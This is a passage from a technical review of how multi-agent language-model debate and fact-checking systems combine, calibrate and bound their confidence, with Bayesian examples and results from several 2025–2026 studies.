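Both formulas follow from Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no question if the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the agents have independent evidence. They don't hold with more options, because the agents may choose different wrong answers. If one agent is 80 percent confident and the other prefers a different answer with 60 percent confidence, the formula gives the first answer a 73 percent probability. On a four-option question, the correct figure is 65 percent if the agents are independent and their errors are spread evenly across the wrong options.

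Debate also makes the agents' evidence overlap. Suppose two agents independently favour the same answer to a yes-or-no question, with 60 and 80 percent confidence. Their combined evidence supports odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6, or 86 percent. If the first agent reads the second's reasoning and correctly raises its own confidence to 86 percent, the formula counts the second agent's evidence twice, multiplying 6 by 4 to give 96 percent.

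Elahi and colleagues found this problem in their results. Although they had calibrated each input, the combined confidence had a higher calibration error than the confidence from an ordinary debate. They corrected it with a discount w:

combined log-odds = w × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

and did the same for disagreements. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For their main method, the discount cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. The discount works like temperature scaling, so the ranking of answers hardly changed.

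A single discount is right only on average. In the example, a w of 0.65 lowers the double-counted 96 percent to 89 percent, close to the correct 86. But if neither agent had read the other's reasoning, the formula would have given the correct 86 percent, and the discount would have lowered it to 76. A w of 0.65 also doesn't measure dependence alone, because it can compensate for other causes of overconfidence, such as step 2 selecting confidences that have just gone up.

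The combination itself improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which Elahi and colleagues measured by dropping the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the rest. Compared with a debate held only when the agents disagreed, the median gain was 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence. Accuracy over all answers stayed close to that of the better single model. They fitted and tested the method separately on each of five sets of questions, so we don't know whether the discount would work on a new set.

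### Calculating Bayes' rule outside the model

Another option is to ask a language model how strong each piece of evidence is and let ordinary software do the update. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this for forecasting rather than debate. Murphy's program searches the web for evidence on yes-or-no questions about future events. Normally the language model states a new probability after each search, along with a written summary of the evidence. In the alternative version,

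posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T)

where λ₁ to λ_T are estimated log likelihood ratios for the results of each search. To get them, the program asks a model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it weren't. With ratings r₁ and r₀,

λ = log( (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5) )

Ratings of 8 and 4, for example, give a likelihood ratio of 1.89.

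The number α is an exponent on the likelihood ratios, and setting it below 1 compensates for counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three articles repeat one report that has a likelihood ratio of 2. Treating them as independent gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and an α of one third reduces this to the correct 2. If the articles were independent, 8 would be correct, and the same α would discard most of the evidence.

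The right exponent also depends on the amount of evidence. In the earlier example, where 75 percent of new challengers repeat an old objection, the right exponent is 1 after one survived challenge, 0.59 after two and 0.28 after nine. A system that used the same exponent for debates of every length would therefore use the wrong one in most of them.

An exponent on the evidence does nothing about an overconfident prior, which needs its own correction. With Platt scaling for the prior, the full formula would be

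posterior log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b + α × (sum of log likelihood ratios)

The w used by Elahi and colleagues shrinks everything at once, which is why they calibrate the confidences first.

Murphy replayed the same searches for 80 questions with both kinds of update. The scores below are converted from his index to ordinary Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
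| Prior alone | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Best explicit update (α = 0.35) | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| Model's own update | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The explicit update improved on the prior but did clearly worse than the model's own judgement, even though Murphy picked the α that scored best on the same 80 questions. When the ratings didn't account for earlier evidence, the best α was only 0.05. When the prompt included the full text of all earlier searches, the best α was zero, meaning the forecasts were best when the program ignored the evidence.

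The problem is probably the ratings rather than Bayes' rule. Murphy calls the ratings surrogates for likelihoods, but asking the model directly for the log likelihood ratio worked worse and often gave the wrong sign. Someone building a debate system could instead count how often right and wrong answers survive debates with known results. Murphy's experiment didn't test this method, or whether an exponent chosen on one kind of question works on another.

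The model's own update was not Bayesian. In one run, it forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. It stayed at 65 percent through several searches, then dropped to 28 percent when it submitted its forecast, without a new search. It had finally taken into account that the site's maps were static images that someone would have to edit by hand. An updating rule that only adds up evidence as it arrives does not allow for this kind of reconsideration. The drop was in the right direction, since the site did not make the change in time.

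### Supplying a prior for each setting

A correction can also fail because the base rate changes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) studies this problem in cases where a retrieved document contradicts what a language model learned in training. The document has much the same role as a challenger in a debate.

One argument is that the size of a disagreement doesn't show who is right. An existing method, AdaCAD, makes a model rely more on a document the more the document changes the model's predictions. In tests with wrong documents, the average size of this change was nearly the same whether the model's remembered answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70 percent of the wrong documents, compared with 20 percent when the model read them without AdaCAD.

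Pham and Tran's system takes an answer from the document and one from the model's memory, and a small classifier estimates the probability that each is correct. The user then states how often documents are right in the current setting, π. If documents were right with frequency π₀ in the training data, the system adjusts the answer from the document as follows:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of π₀

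This is the same base-rate shift as in the observer's formula. Suppose a classifier was trained in a setting where 25 percent of documents were right, and it gives a document's answer a 40 percent probability of being right. In a setting where 75 percent are right, the odds are nine times as high, so the probability rises to 86 percent. The adjustment is exact if the original probability was calibrated and the evidence has the same distribution in both settings among right documents and among wrong ones.

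However, the system doesn't change its confidence in the answer from memory. If that answer conflicts with the document's and started at 50 percent, the two confidences would now add up to 136 percent, so they can't both be posterior probabilities. Under the same assumption, Bayes' rule would lower confidence in the remembered answer to 12 percent. The system would pick the same answer here either way.

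The system worked well on the kind of question used to develop it. When the stated prior was the true one, 25 percent, the expected calibration error was 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.054 for a Llama model. The error rose as the stated prior moved away from 25 percent. The percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 45.3 for Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. For Llama, the figures were 35.0 and 27.5.

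Pham and Tran then ran a preregistered test on ClashEval, a set of questions with text passages instead of the structured facts used in training. The system's average confidence in its answers was 49 percent, but only 18 percent of them were correct. Calibration error was lowest when the stated prior matched the true share of correct documents, but it was still high. The prior moved confidence in the right direction, and with Llama the system still beat several competitors. But a method that mostly ignored the documents and declined to answer 62 percent of the questions scored higher.

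For debates on a new kind of question, someone would therefore have to measure the survival rates again as well as the base rate.

### Limiting the error rate instead

Even without a reliable probability for each answer, it may be possible to limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, do this for teams of models that check claims. They lower a claim's score when the agents disagree about the facts, then use labelled claims to choose a threshold for accepting it. The threshold limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. With a limit of 2 percent, their method accepted 71.7 percent of the true claims (its recall), while simpler scores reached 47.4 percent.

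This improves how the score ranks claims. A better ranking lets the system accept more true claims at the same error limit, but the score needn't be a probability, and stretching its scale wouldn't change which claims are accepted once the threshold is refitted.

The procedure for choosing the threshold is called Learn then Test. It assumes that each possible threshold lets through too many errors, and accepts a threshold only if the labelled data make that assumption implausible. Even if every accepted claim in the sample is true, it takes 114 of them to show with 90 percent confidence that the error rate at one fixed threshold is below 2 percent.

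The strength of such a guarantee depends on the procedure. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) explains that Learn then Test keeps the error rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, over random draws of the labelled sample. A related method, conformal risk control, keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over those draws. In one experiment with an average guarantee, the system met its target on only about 60 percent of the data splits.

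These guarantees hold only if later claims come from the same source as the labelled ones. They also apply only to the accepted claims as a group, so the error rate can be much higher for claims about obscure people, as with overall calibration.

Neither SVR-MAD nor the penalty for disagreement can detect a hallucination that all the agents share, but the threshold still accounts for such hallucinations if they are as common in the labelled sample as in later use. *Calibration Is Not Verification* recommends measuring agreement between the agents' first answers, which they give before influencing one another.

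Calibrating a score does not replace setting an error limit directly. *E-valuator* (2025) reports a test in which recalibrated scores failed to keep the false-alarm rate below the intended level. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that score below the threshold and are therefore flagged as failures, whereas a calibrated score gives the probability that a run with that score is successful.

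Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, apply an error limit to debate itself. SVR-MAD stops once an answer has survived a fixed number of challenges, whereas their system stops when similar past debates were right often enough. Three models debate for up to four rounds. After each round, the software averages their probabilities for each option and notes the highest average and its lead over the next. It then finds k earlier debates with similar values and known answers, and calculates

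lower bound = share correct − allowance for dissimilarity − √( log(12/δ) / 2k )

The last term allows for chance in small samples. The 12 is four rounds times three possible values of k, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, set at 3 percent. With the largest k, 512, this term is 7.6 points, so the lower bound can't exceed 92.4 percent even if all 512 debates ended with the right answer.

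If the lower bound reaches 1 − α, the system gives its answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round a person takes over. The guarantee is

P(system answers and is wrong) ≤ δ + α + ε

where ε allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. It depends on four assumptions:

1. The labelled questions are drawn in the same way as the new ones.
2. The two numbers use only the debate so far.
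3. The allowance for dissimilarity is large enough.
4. ε is large enough.

If the third or fourth assumption may fail, the probability of that failure must be added to the limit. Wang and colleagues provide checks for these assumptions but say that passing them does not prove the assumptions hold.

The limit also covers all questions, including those the system passes to a person. Suppose α is 5 percent, δ is 3 percent and ε is 2 percent, for a total of 10 percent. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, the limit on the error rate among its answers is 5 + 2 + 3/0.2 = 22 percent.

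In tests on six sets of questions, the system answered up to 84 percent of the questions in a set, with up to 96 percent accuracy on those it answered. On some harder sets, it left the questions to people. Where it did answer, it used 9 to 12 percent of its error budget, but this is weak evidence of safety because Wang and colleagues chose each budget so that the system would use at most 10 percent of it on held-out training questions. They considered budgets of up to five times the error rate the system would have if it answered every question, and it could meet any budget above that rate without passing any questions to people.
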